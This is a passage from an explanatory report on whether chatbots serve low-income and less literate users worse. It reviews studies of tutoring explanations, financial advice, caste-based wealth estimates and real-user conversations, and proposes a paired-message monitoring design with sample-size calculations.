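An explanation that is too simple is also harder for a student to correct than one that is too hard. Students will usually notice when an explanation is too hard and can ask for a simpler one, but they may never find out what a simple one left out. A chatbot can avoid most of this guesswork by asking what the student has already studied, or by offering several levels and letting the student choose, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. Since asking takes only one short question, there seems to be little reason to guess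 from income.

Another option is to adapt to the person's own writing, which at least reflects that person and not an average. Models don't seem to be very good at this. In their 2026 study of social media, Bassignana and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions from lower-status and upper-status communities. They asked the models to continue each text, then compared the continuations with the originals on 94 features, such as word length, pronouns and sentence structure.

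The models picked up some differences, such as the more frequent pronouns and adverbs in lower-status posts, but generally adjusted their style only a little. Telling them to match the writer's style, tone and diction hardly helped. Telling them the writer's class had a larger effect, but they often exaggerated the differences. With this information, all four models used shorter words than real lower-status writers on Reddit and longer words than real upper-status ones. Mistral and Qwen also wrote more for upper-status users, although the real upper-status posts tended to be shorter.

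When Gemma, one of the four models, was given 80 words of a post instead of 20, it matched the upper-status style slightly better than the lower-status one. This is weak evidence, from a single model, that some models match the style of richer writers better. Continuing someone's post is also a different task from answering their question. The study still gives some reason to distrust adaptation based on a label, because the label moved the models more towards a stereotype than towards the way people actually write.

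Researchers can distinguish helpful adaptation from worse service by checking whether the simpler reply keeps the same facts, steps and options. Before looking at any replies, someone who knows the subject would list what a full answer needs, then mark each reply against the list and measure its reading level separately. Shorter words are a helpful adaptation if the reply keeps everything on the list, but a reply that drops items gives the reader less help, however friendly the wording. Repeated runs with the same profile would show how often items disappear by chance.

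Fitting the list to each question takes some judgement, because income can properly change the right answer to a question about investing, for example. The test also doesn't measure tone, since a reply can contain every step and still talk down to the student.

### One circuit, two explanations

Gupta and colleagues print two of Qwen's explanations of the same exam question, which are good examples to try this test on. In the question, a lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply. The lamp uses 500 watts and has 100 volts across it. The student has to find the phase angle, which is how far the current runs ahead of the supply voltage in each cycle.

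The current is 500/100 = 5 amps, so the lamp's resistance is 100/5 = 20 ohms. The impedance of the whole circuit, its total opposition to the current, is 200/5 = 40 ohms. The cosine of the phase angle is 20/40, so the angle is 60 degrees.

The explanation for a high-income student at an IIT scored grade 18.66, while the one for a disabled, low-income rural student at a state college scored 8.42.

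| What a full answer needs | High-income student | Low-income student |
|---|---|---|
| What a phase angle is | Missing | Explained |
| Current of 5 amps | Worked out | Worked out |
| Lamp's resistance of 20 ohms | Used but not worked out | Missing |
| Impedance of 40 ohms | Worked out | Missing |
| Phase angle of 60 degrees | Worked out | Missing |

The explanation for the low-income student fails the test because it stops before reaching the answer. But the researchers had limited every reply to 512 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, and Qwen used all of them on the basics. Without the limit, Qwen might have reached the answer, and this explanation could then have been the better of the two for a beginner, since it covers what a phase angle is and how a lamp differs from a capacitor.

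The high-income student's explanation isn't as good as its grade suggests. Much of its prose is an opening paragraph about the student's prestigious background, whose long sentences raise the reading level but teach no physics. Both explanations also wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The two voltages don't peak at the same time, so the correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The longer explanation still reaches the correct answer of 60 degrees because its final step doesn't use the wrong voltage.

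A gap of ten grades therefore doesn't show which student got the better physics lesson. It also can't be attributed to income, because the two students differed in caste, college, home area and disability too. To measure how much low income alone affects the lesson, researchers would have to change only that label, remove the length limit and count the missing steps.

The same test is easier to apply to the hospital cases. If a model recommends a CT scan for a high-income patient but no further tests for a low-income patient with identical symptoms, the low-income patient has lost an option. A doctor worried about the cost could still recommend the scan and then discuss how to pay for it.

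## Financial advice and the share of the gap that comes from the prompt

Those experiments were paired tests, which keep the request fixed, so the students and patients in them had the same problem whatever their income. In ordinary use, people who know less about a subject ask different questions and mention different facts. If they get worse advice, the cause may be what they asked, how the model treats people like them, or both. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two causes for advice on spending, saving and investing.

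The researchers recruited 1,000 American adults through Prolific and asked each of them to write three messages to a chatbot in their own words. The first described the person's finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept the messages of 952 people. Each person's three messages averaged 97 words in total, and only 45% of people mentioned a dollar amount in any of them. Everyone also took a five-question quiz on financial knowledge.

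The people in each group wrote their own messages, with no biography or dialect added, so the groups differ in everything they wrote, including what they asked for. Low financial literacy overlaps with poverty but isn't the same thing. About 18% of the people who got at least one quiz question wrong were unemployed, compared with 8% of those who got all five right.

### From one message to a lifetime of saving

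Slightly cautious advice does little harm in one year, but the harm can add up over forty, so Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people from age 22, when they have no savings, until death. In each simulated year, a program picks a set of messages written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any figures in them with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 replies in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turns the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then draws the year's pay, job losses and market returns at random, and repeats the process with the new balances.

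In one example, a 25-year-old user who earned about $75,000 wanted to go out more without running down $80,000 in savings. The program assigned that user's messages to a simulated 26-year-old with a salary of $68,810 and savings of $24,380. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investments of perhaps 15–25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 of safe savings and $12,445 in stock funds.

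To compare two groups, the researchers ran the simulation twice, once with each group's messages, and kept pay, job losses and market returns the same.

| Whose messages | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Share of savings in stocks | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one quiz answer wrong | All five right | $46,000 (4.1%) less | 1.64 points lower | More |
| No recent use of AI for financial advice | Recent use | $100,000 (5.7%) less | 0.43 points lower | 4.32% less |
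| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) less | 2.94 points lower | Nearly the same |

The percentages come from logarithms of wealth, so they don't rise in step with the dollar amounts.

Messages from the less literate group led to more saving but less wealth, because more of the money stayed in safer assets. The simulation assumes that stocks return an average of 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe savings, so holding 1.64 points less in stocks lowers the annual return by about a tenth of a point. Chance affects the advice any one user gets more than this group difference does. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 points. That random variation can raise or lower the share, but the group difference consistently lowers it for less literate users.

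Advice that leads to less wealth isn't always worse. Holding fewer stocks reduces risk, and may be better for someone who would panic in a crash. The simulation also leaves out debt and counts loan repayments as spending. Paying off a high-interest credit card before investing is often excellent advice for a person with little money, but if GPT-5.2 recommends it, the simulated person ends up with less wealth. More than half of the less literate group got four of the five questions right, so a comparison with people who got most of them wrong might show a larger gap.

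The gap is also small compared with how much the advice could help people in general. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, whereas nearly everyone in the main simulation had more than that by age 30. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly for decades.

### Separating the request from the response

Choukhmane and colleagues measured two sources of the gap separately, for both gender and race. For gender, they took the 83% of message sets that didn't reveal whether a man or a woman had written them, and inserted "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. If the advice changes with the label while the rest of the text stays the same, the model is responding to gender, which the researchers call the supply effect. If the advice differs between men's and women's messages with the same label, the difference comes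 from something they wrote, which the researchers call the demand effect.

Suppose a model recommends putting these percentages of savings into stocks:

| | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written by men | 66 | 64 |
| Messages written by women | 62 | 60 |

The full gap is 66 − 60 = 6 points. Moving down either column changes only the author and lowers the figure by 4 points, while moving along either row changes only the label and lowers it by 2. So two thirds of the gap comes from the request and one third from the response. The effects are rarely this uniform in real results. If the bottom right figure were 57, the label would lower the figure by 2 points for men's messages and 5 for women's. The label's average effect would then be 3.5 points and the author's 5.5, which add up to the full gap of 9.

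These are the actual results for the share of savings in diversified stock funds, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Full gap | From what people wrote | From the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −1.50 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Black and White respondents | +0.69 | +0.66 | +0.03 |
| Asian and White respondents | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.16 |

The label accounts for about a third of the gender gap, though given the uncertainty in both estimates, its share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Neither racial label had a significant effect. Small differences in riskier holdings, such as individual stocks and crypto, came almost entirely from what people wrote. There were no clear differences in how much GPT-5.2 told people to save.

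Other researchers have also found that a gender label changes the advice. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed only the word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models, and the models recommended 1.8 points less in stock funds. The gap shrank when the prompt gave more information about the investor, which suggests that a label matters most when a model has little other information. Human advisers also treat women differently. In *Gender differences in financial advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 27,000 real meetings and found that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women than to men, and less often gave women a discount on the same fund.

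The split probably understates the model's part. A woman's messages may suggest her gender through their style or subject, and the split counts any reaction to those hints as an effect of what she wrote. Choukhmane and colleagues likewise caution that a model unaffected by racial labels could still react to names or dialect. Their caution is reasonable, since Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect and explicit labels shift answers differently.

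The paper reports no split for financial literacy. In one sense the whole $46,000 gap comes from the prompt, because GPT-5.2 saw nothing else. But the messages convey both what people want and how much they seem to know, and the model could be responding to either. A label wouldn't separate these well, because "I know little about investing" is information that should affect the advice. It would be better to rewrite the less literate group's messages in the other group's vocabulary, keeping every fact and request, and see how much of the gap remained.

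### Should the assistant make up for a poor question?

People go to an adviser partly because they don't know what to ask, so the prompt's share of the gap isn't entirely the user's doing. Choukhmane and colleagues print a message from a less literate respondent who wants to invest in something that will make money and admits to knowing "very little about stocks". A competent human adviser would ask when the person will need the money, whether they have debts, and which stocks they already own. A chatbot that skips those questions and gives vague or overcautious advice has given worse help than it could have, even if the vague message caused the gap.

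In the example from the more literate group, a futures trader with a $10,000 account makes three or four trades a day and wants a better strategy. The trader knows the vocabulary and writes a more precise message, but many advisers would want to question the plan itself.

Some differences in advice should remain. Women's messages mentioned debt and safe deposits more often than men's, and someone with debts may be right to hold fewer stocks. As with simpler explanations for students, the test is whether the advice fits the person or just leaves something out. A gap seems acceptable if it reflects the user's circumstances or a preference they would stand by after hearing the alternatives, but the assistant has failed if the user's answers to one or two obvious questions would remove the gap.

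GPT-5.2 does fill in some of what respondents leave out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money within easy reach, but 84% of the replies did, usually because they recommended an emergency fund. However, the study couldn't test whether it helps for the model to ask questions, because each exchange ended after one reply. The study even penalised asking, because its program recorded any reply that named no amount to spend or save as advice to spend the year's whole income.

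There is some evidence that a fuller request gets better advice. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by about as much, even though most had savings to draw on. The researchers then replaced the respondents' messages with their own prompt, which listed the person's finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as an adviser trained in lifetime planning. With this prompt, spending fell less and recovered sooner.

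Adding the missing figures to the respondents' own messages hardly changed the advice after a job loss, so their absence wasn't the main reason. The instructions and assumptions seem to have mattered more, and a developer could build those into the chatbot so users wouldn't need to know about them. Nobody has tested whether this would narrow the gap between more and less literate users.

Models don't reliably ask users for the information they need. In *RealFin* (2026), models often answered finance questions even when necessary conditions had been removed. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions about Indian investment funds along with an ambiguously labelled figure. Only 1 of 162 answers included a question for the user, though the prompt included an instruction to use any data provided, which may have discouraged questions.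 The newer GPT-6.1 Sol made far fewer mistakes on the same questions and mostly pointed out the problem or asked for clarification.

A model that asks for missing facts may still stop too soon. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed facts from problems in subjects such as logic and medicine and let models request them one at a time. In logic problems with two facts missing, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also did worse when more facts were missing. If the same holds for financial questions, people who leave out the most will get the worst help even when the model asks questions.

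Questions take effort to answer, and someone who has never invested may not know their "risk tolerance". They could more easily say whether they would need the money if they lost their job. Yadav and colleagues suggest that an assistant should first use what it knows about the user, then state its assumption and give the main alternatives, and ask only when it has no basis for an answer. Two clearly labelled answers may help a less confident user more than a string of questions.

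### Wealth guessed from gender and caste

A model may guess how much money users have when they don't say. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collects 31,734 replies by GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from fictional Indians. Their profiles varied in gender, age, education, employment, caste and home district, but didn't include income or savings. Along with its advice, GPT-4o estimated each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice.

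The estimates depended heavily on social labels. In the smallest part of the dataset, GPT-4o estimated average wealth at about 204,000 rupees for college-educated people and about 52,000 for uneducated people. Estimated wealth, income and savings together came to about 87,000 rupees less for members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official categories for historically excluded groups, than for people in the "General" category. When the profile didn't mention caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category.

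GPT-4o's advice also differed by caste, mentioning government schemes in 34% of replies to General profiles, compared with 71% for Scheduled Castes and 74% for Scheduled Tribes. These mentions may help someone who qualifies for a scheme, but they are less useful to a well-paid engineer from the same caste.

Men's estimated resources were 60% higher than women's on average, but nearly all of that gap came from older people. There was almost no gap at 18, 25 and 30, while at 70 it was 54%. Mahajan reports that naming the person's district reduced the gap after advice from 46.8% to 7.9%. However, all the profiles with a district were aged 25, and at that age the gap was only 3.6% even when no district was named. The reduction therefore seems to come from leaving out older people rather than from naming the district.

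The guesses may be reasonable on average. Across Indian states, they correlated at over 0.8 with income per head. But a guess that is reasonable on average can still be wrong for the person asking, and a wrong guess affects the rest of the reply. In the parts of the dataset that don't name a district, GPT-4o's estimates of resources before and after the advice correlated at 0.98 or more, so the gap in predicted outcomes there largely repeats the gap in the first guess and isn't separate evidence that the advice was worse.

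The estimates were also part of a fixed reply format, so GPT-4o may not make such explicit guesses in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o is a single model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. When Yadav and colleagues gave models tools for looking up an investor's details, weaker models assumed a typical investor, while the newest looked up the missing fact without being told to.

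## Measuring the gap among real users

Real people wrote the financial messages, but Choukhmane and colleagues collected them for a simulation, so the writers never acted on the advice. To find out whether poorer users get worse help in practice, researchers need conversations that people actually have with chatbots and a way to estimate what the chatbot would have told a different user.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants had reported details such as their gender, age, ethnicity, religion, country, education and employment status. The researchers added a new question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it next, and sent the whole exchange to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The new question was worded identically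 for every user, so only the earlier conversation could make the answers differ.

The study used about 100 questions on each of five subjects: whether to seek medical help for a symptom, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts, and what starting salary to ask for. The salary questions required a dollar amount and the others a yes or no. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

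### Sensitivity and bias

They calculated two scores for each group. One, the sensitivity score, is the percentage of questions on which a model's answers to that group differ significantly from its answers to a reference group, such as men or White users. About 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance, and differences are easier to detect in larger groups, so the scores aren't a reliable way to rank groups.

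A high sensitivity score doesn't mean that a group gets worse answers, because the model might answer "yes" to women more often on 15 questions and less often on another 15. The bias score measures whether the shifts go in a consistent direction across all the questions on a subject. It is a difference in log odds, where the log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of −0.05 would lower a 50% chance of "yes" to 48.8%.

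Both models were highly sensitive to ethnicity and gender, and on some subjects their answers differed between groups on more than half the questions. The consistent shifts were much smaller. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400, about half a percent of an $80,000 salary. With 8,011 conversations and 100 questions, each model gave about 800,000 answers on a subject, so even a tiny shift could be statistically significant.

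Some of the shifts favoured groups that often face discrimination. Both models tended to recommend medical help more often to non-White users than to White ones, though less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and was more likely to tell women that the law was on their side. Qwen was more likely to tell Black users the same. But a favourable answer can be wrong, and a tenant who is wrongly told that a landlord has broken the law may lose money on a hopeless claim.

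The title attributes these differences to how people talk, but the conversations also differed in what people talked about. In two of PRISM's three types of conversation, users were told to discuss their values or something controversial. A model might therefore react to a user's opinions or stated identity rather than to grammar or vocabulary. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have said who they were. They also chose versions of the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

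### Benefits, education and employment

The benefits questions matter most to people with little money. They covered 50 US programmes, with one question about someone who was eligible for each programme and one about someone who wasn't. One question described a member of an American Indian tribe with "limited income and resources" and asked about a financial assistance programme.

Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible. The chart of these results has a scale marked only to −0.05, so the shift was probably about one percentage point or less. It is also unclear whether the shift did harm, because half the questions described people who weren't eligible and the bias score doesn't account for whether an answer is correct. A model that says "eligible" less often might be giving more wrong answers to people who qualify, or fewer wrong answers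 to people who don't. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could have reported the two kinds of mistake separately. The distinction matters because a wrong "no" can keep a poor family from getting a benefit it needs, while a wrong "yes" usually leads to a wasted application.

The paper shows its results for education and employment only in charts, without discussing them. For legal questions, the education scale is marked from −0.04 to 0.04, relative to people with a bachelor's degree. Shifts of that size would move an even chance to 49% or 51%. The employment scale goes down to −0.08, which would move an even chance to 48%. So education and employment seem to have had little consistent effect on legal answers.

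Even small effects of education would be hard to interpret, because the estimates account for gender and ethnicity but not age, and the models were particularly sensitive to age. If the older people in PRISM were less likely to have degrees, an apparent effect of education could be an effect of age. The study is therefore weak evidence about social class, but researchers could learn more from its method if they collected household income along with the conversations and counted wrong answers about benefits.

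### Comparing replies without exposing private chats

A company that runs a chatbot can test it on messages its users really send. At OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used 1.1 million messages that users had sent to ChatGPT for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats, so they sent the model the same message under different names, such as Ashley or Anthony. The names suggested a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups.

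To protect privacy, software first removed personal details from the messages. GPT-4o then served as the researchers' "language model research assistant", sorting the messages by task, comparing the replies and producing overall statistics. People reviewed its general descriptions before publication. The human raters who checked its judgements saw only messages from two public datasets.

The researchers used GPT-4o to find pairs of replies that reflected a harmful stereotype, such as engineering projects for a man and teaching projects for a woman. Chance alone would produce some of these pairs. If a model suggests engineering half the time and teaching half the time, regardless of gender, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the matching ones, which leaves zero in this example.

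The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for random messages. GPT-4o's ratings of quality, which covered accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone and other criteria, did not differ significantly by gender or race. This is reassuring about the effects of names, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect the effects of differences in writing style and subject. They also list socioeconomic status among the characteristics they left out. The private messages came from subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid service, so poorer users were probably under-represented.

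The same method could test whether replies change when users say they have a low income. ChatGPT lets users write a short profile, and the researchers published the instructions that accompany it. Someone could replace "My name is Ashley" with "My family has a low income" and compare the replies. But those instructions tell the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may weaken any effect. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the profile, so a test that uses only the profile might miss part of the problem.

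### The same questions in people's own accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the replies. The researchers also sent the prompts directly to the same models, with no account or history.

Replies varied much more in people's own accounts than without an account. When asked to name companies the user might like, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice science question, replies in users' accounts included all four possible answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models' answers already varied, so these results are weak evidence of how often users get wrong answers to ordinary questions.

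Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to personalisation. But a consumer app can also use different hidden instructions and settings from direct access to the model, which would change replies even for a user with no history. A better comparison would include the same app with memory switched off, and repeated answers from the same account.

This method could reveal whether a chatbot treats people differently because of what it has learned about them over months, which a paired test with a new account can't do. Two of the prompts asked which credit cards to apply for and which California neighbourhoods to consider for buying a house. If the chatbot tended to recommend worse cards to low-income users, and those cards suited them no better, that would be direct evidence of a class gap. However, the survey asked about gender, race, sexual orientation and age, not income or education. Everyone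 also pasted identical text, so the test couldn't show how a user's own spelling or dialect affects replies.

Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some were reluctant to create or log into an account, and others found the chatbot too slow. If people who quit for these reasons are more often poor or less used to technology, the results will under-represent the users this report is about.

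### The education level of prompts and replies

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its model, Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The averages for prompts and replies correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. The report concludes that Claude tends to give sophisticated replies only to sophisticated prompts.

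These correlations compare places rather than individual people. Even if the level of a reply had nothing to do with the level of the individual prompt within any country, a country that uses Claude mostly for software would have higher averages for both prompts and replies than one that uses it mostly for everyday tasks. Software requests and the replies to them both needed about 13.8 years of education, compared with 9.1 to 9.4 years for personal and everyday tasks. Differences in what people ask for could therefore produce much of the correlation.

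The June edition comes closer to measuring individual users. Anthropic (2026) gives a correlation of 0.87 "across conversations", though the comparison in that sentence is between types of output, such as recipes and academic papers. On average, replies were written about one year of education above the prompts. Anthropic suggests some of this gap may arise because people type informally while Claude replies in polished prose. The gap was close to zero for emails, blog posts and academic papers, perhaps because users had supplied a draft or source material.

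If people with less schooling write simpler prompts, these results suggest that they get simpler replies. As with the explanations for students, that could be helpful adaptation or a loss of content. The January report also estimates that Claude succeeded in about 70% of conversations on tasks that needed less than a high school education, compared with 66% for college-level ones, but the simpler tasks were also easier. To learn whether class affects the quality of help, Anthropic would have to compare people who asked for the same thing and check what each reply left out.

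### A monitoring design

Comparing the success rates of rich and poor users directly could be misleading, even if a company knew their incomes. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among users doing the same narrow tasks, the difference was about 3 points. If richer people started using chatbots earlier, a gap in success caused by experience could be mistaken for unfair treatment.

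A company can avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same person's message. Outsiders can audit a chatbot with invented prompts, as Harvey and colleagues did with Rufus, but usually only the company can sample what its customers write. It could monitor the gap in six steps.

1. **Sample messages from people who have agreed to take part.** The sample should be random within each subject, so that questions about evictions or benefits aren't lost among requests for recipes. Taking one message per person keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result. Software should remove names and addresses before anyone reads the messages.

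2. **Rewrite each message in standard English.** The tenant's misspelled question about the deposit would become the correctly spelled one. The rewrite corrects spelling, grammar and dialect, but adds no facts or requests. It shouldn't mention the small claims court, for example, because the tenant didn't.

3. **Check that the meaning hasn't changed.** A second person, who speaks the dialect if there is one, lists the facts and requests in both versions. When the original is ambiguous, the company can ask the user what they meant. It should also report how many messages it discards, because the hardest messages to understand may be the ones that get the worst replies.

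4. **Answer both versions under the same conditions.** The model, settings, hidden instructions and stored memories should all be the same. If the company switches off memory for the test, it will miss any harm that depends on what the chatbot already knows about the user.

5. **Grade the replies blind.** Graders see the two replies in random order beside the standard version of the request. They don't know which reply came from which version, though a reply that imitates the user's spelling may give it away.

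6. **Record four outcomes separately.** Graders note whether each reply refuses, whether it is accurate, which necessary facts or steps it omits, and whether it is condescending. A single overall score could hide a rise in condescension behind an improvement in accuracy.

Rewriting a message into standard English might also improve it in other ways, such as by putting the question first. The company can check for this by running the same rewriter on messages already in standard English. If those also get better replies after rewriting, part of the apparent gap comes from clearer phrasing.

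The company should also have the model answer some unchanged messages twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance, as a baseline. In a live product, the company can measure how often people have to rephrase a question before they get a useful answer, which it can't do by testing single replies.

This design measures only the harm caused by how a message is written. Both versions contain the same request, so the design can't measure what people lose by asking a less useful question, which is the part of the gap that Choukhmane and colleagues traced to the prompt.

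### How many pairs are enough?

Most pairs will probably get equally good replies, so they won't help show which version gets better ones. If graders prefer the reply to the standard version in 6% of pairs and the reply to the original in 4%, the company needs enough pairs to distinguish this two-point difference from chance.

With 1,960 pairs, the expected counts are 117.6 favouring the standard version and 78.4 favouring the original, a difference of 39.2. If the writing made no difference, each of these 196 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √196, or 14. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, or about 27 pairs. The expected difference is 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap, known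 as 80% power.

The general formula, where *a* and *b* are the shares of pairs that favour each version, is:

*n* = [1.96√(*a* + *b*) + 0.84√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)]² / (*a* − *b*)²

| Example | Standard version better | Original better | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 6% | 4% | About 1,960 |
| The same gap with more random variation | 16% | 14% | About 5,900 |
| A rarer outcome, such as refusal | 1.2% | 0.8% | About 9,800 |

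The gap is harder to detect when a model's replies are inconsistent, because random differences add to both columns. Averaging several replies to each version would reduce this problem. Testing four outcomes also makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level among them would raise the number of pairs needed in the first example to about 2,800.

These figures count only messages that needed rewriting. If one message in ten needs it, the company has to sample about 19,600 messages to get 1,960 useful pairs. Comparing income groups requires even more pairs. If the split was 6% to 4% among low-income users and 5% to 5% among high-income users, the company would need about 3,900 pairs from each group to detect the difference between the groups with the same power.

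### Missing income data

Chatbot companies don't usually know how much their users earn, but they could ask. For the June edition, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to records of how those people used Claude, with methods designed to protect their privacy. A similar survey could ask about household income and education. But the people who answer may be unusual. About 30% of Anthropic's respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% of respondents were women.

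Researchers could also recruit people whose income is already on record, such as members of a survey panel, and ask them to share some of their chatbot messages. In March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI used such a panel to ask roughly 5,000 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The polling company Ipsos runs the panel, chooses its members by sampling addresses, and has their household incomes on file.

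A panel would also cover several chatbots, whose users differ in wealth. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the Epoch AI survey, Claude's weekly users in the United States were much wealthier than those of rival assistants. A study of Claude's users alone would therefore under-represent poorer people.

A company could instead infer income from people's chats, but this has serious drawbacks. Someone who asks about food stamps or an eviction hasn't agreed to let the company label them as poor. The label could leak, or the company might later use it to target advertising. The label would also often be wrong. The program that Bassignana and colleagues trained predicted a writer's class only weakly from a single prompt. Longer histories would probably reveal more, but they are also more private.

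Inferring users' income can also make the analysis circular. If a program classifies people as poor because they misspell words, the "low-income" group will contain many people who misspell. A gap between the groups would then show only that misspelled messages get worse replies, which the company could have learned without inferring anyone's income.

The company may not need to link each chat to the user's income. The monitoring test estimates how much a type of writing affects replies, and a separate survey can estimate how often people at each income level write that way. Suppose 20% of messages from low-income users need rewriting, compared with 10% from high-income users, and rewriting improves the replies to a net 2% of such messages. Then low-income users get a worse reply because of their writing in a net 0.4% of all their messages, compared with 0.2% for high-income users. This assumes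 that the effect is the same for both groups, which may be false if poorer users make more serious errors or ask about different subjects. Estimating the effect separately for each subject and severity of error would help.

Even anonymous results can expose people if a group is small. For the January report, Anthropic excluded any group, such as people in one country doing one task, with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 user accounts. A company that monitors rare dialects would need a similar rule, but would then have no results for some of the smallest groups.

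### Graders that share the bias

A model can grade thousands of pairs more easily than people can, but it may share the chatbot's bias. If it scores formal English higher, it could mark down an informal reply that contains every necessary fact, which would exaggerate the gap. If it is given the user's misspelled message, it could rate a thin reply as good enough for someone who writes that way, which would hide the gap. Giving it only the standard version of the request helps with the second problem but not the first.

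When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which group had received which reply, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. So they hid the groups, asked it to match each reply to a group, and averaged its judgements over both orders of the replies.

GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating, but its judgements of which reply used simpler language correlated at only 0.48. The question about simpler language is closer to what someone monitoring class differences would ask. Using Claude or Llama models for the stereotype ratings didn't substantially improve agreement with people, so switching to another company's model may not make the ratings more reliable.

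Models can also be poor judges of what users value. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of personalised research reports real users had liked. None did better than always giving the more common answer.

A company can test its grader before relying on it. It could take a good reply to the deposit question and rewrite it in plain, informal English without losing any facts. A fair grader should give both versions the same score for accuracy and completeness. The company could then delete the deadline for returning the deposit and check whether the completeness score falls. Asking the grader specific questions, such as whether the reply gives the correct deadline, leaves less room for bias than asking which reply is better.

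People should still grade part of the sample, especially for condescension, and some of them should speak the dialects in question. Human graders have biases too, but the company can check whether different groups of graders disagree. Having two people each spend five minutes on every one of the 1,960 pairs would take about 330 hours of work, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford.

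## How training produces the gap and how it might be corrected

A company that finds a gap still has to work out where it came from. Developers train a chatbot in stages. They first filter a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and train a model to predict it chunk by chunk. They then fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. Finally, they train it to give replies that people prefer, often using a reward model trained on human preferences to score replies.

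Researchers have found differences in how each stage of training handles dialect, mostly African American English. But hardly anyone has changed one stage and then checked whether the finished chatbot gives people better help, so the evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence that gaps exist.

### What filters remove from the training text

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a program trained on tweets to search public collections of training text for African American English. It flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in each collection, except for one limited to educational pages, where the share was even lower. Many were flagged by mistake. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics checked a sample of the flagged documents from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The rest included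 lists of search terms and rappers' names.

C4 exists in two versions, with and without a filter that drops any page containing a banned word. Going by the published counts, the filter removed about 37% of the documents flagged as African American English, compared with about 8% of all documents. It also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that omit "to be" were the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. Rufus failed on this construction, but nobody outside Amazon knows whether similar filtering caused the failure.

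Many developers now use filters that score each page for quality or toxicity. Deas and colleagues tried 16 of these filters on another collection, and 13 gave lower scores to documents flagged as African American English than to documents flagged as standard English. This is weaker evidence than the word list, because the documents also differed in subject and quality. In C4, the native speakers found the dialect in less than a third of the documents that the flagging program rated most likely to contain it, so the low scores may partly reflect spam. Most of the filters scored transcripts of real interviews higher than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

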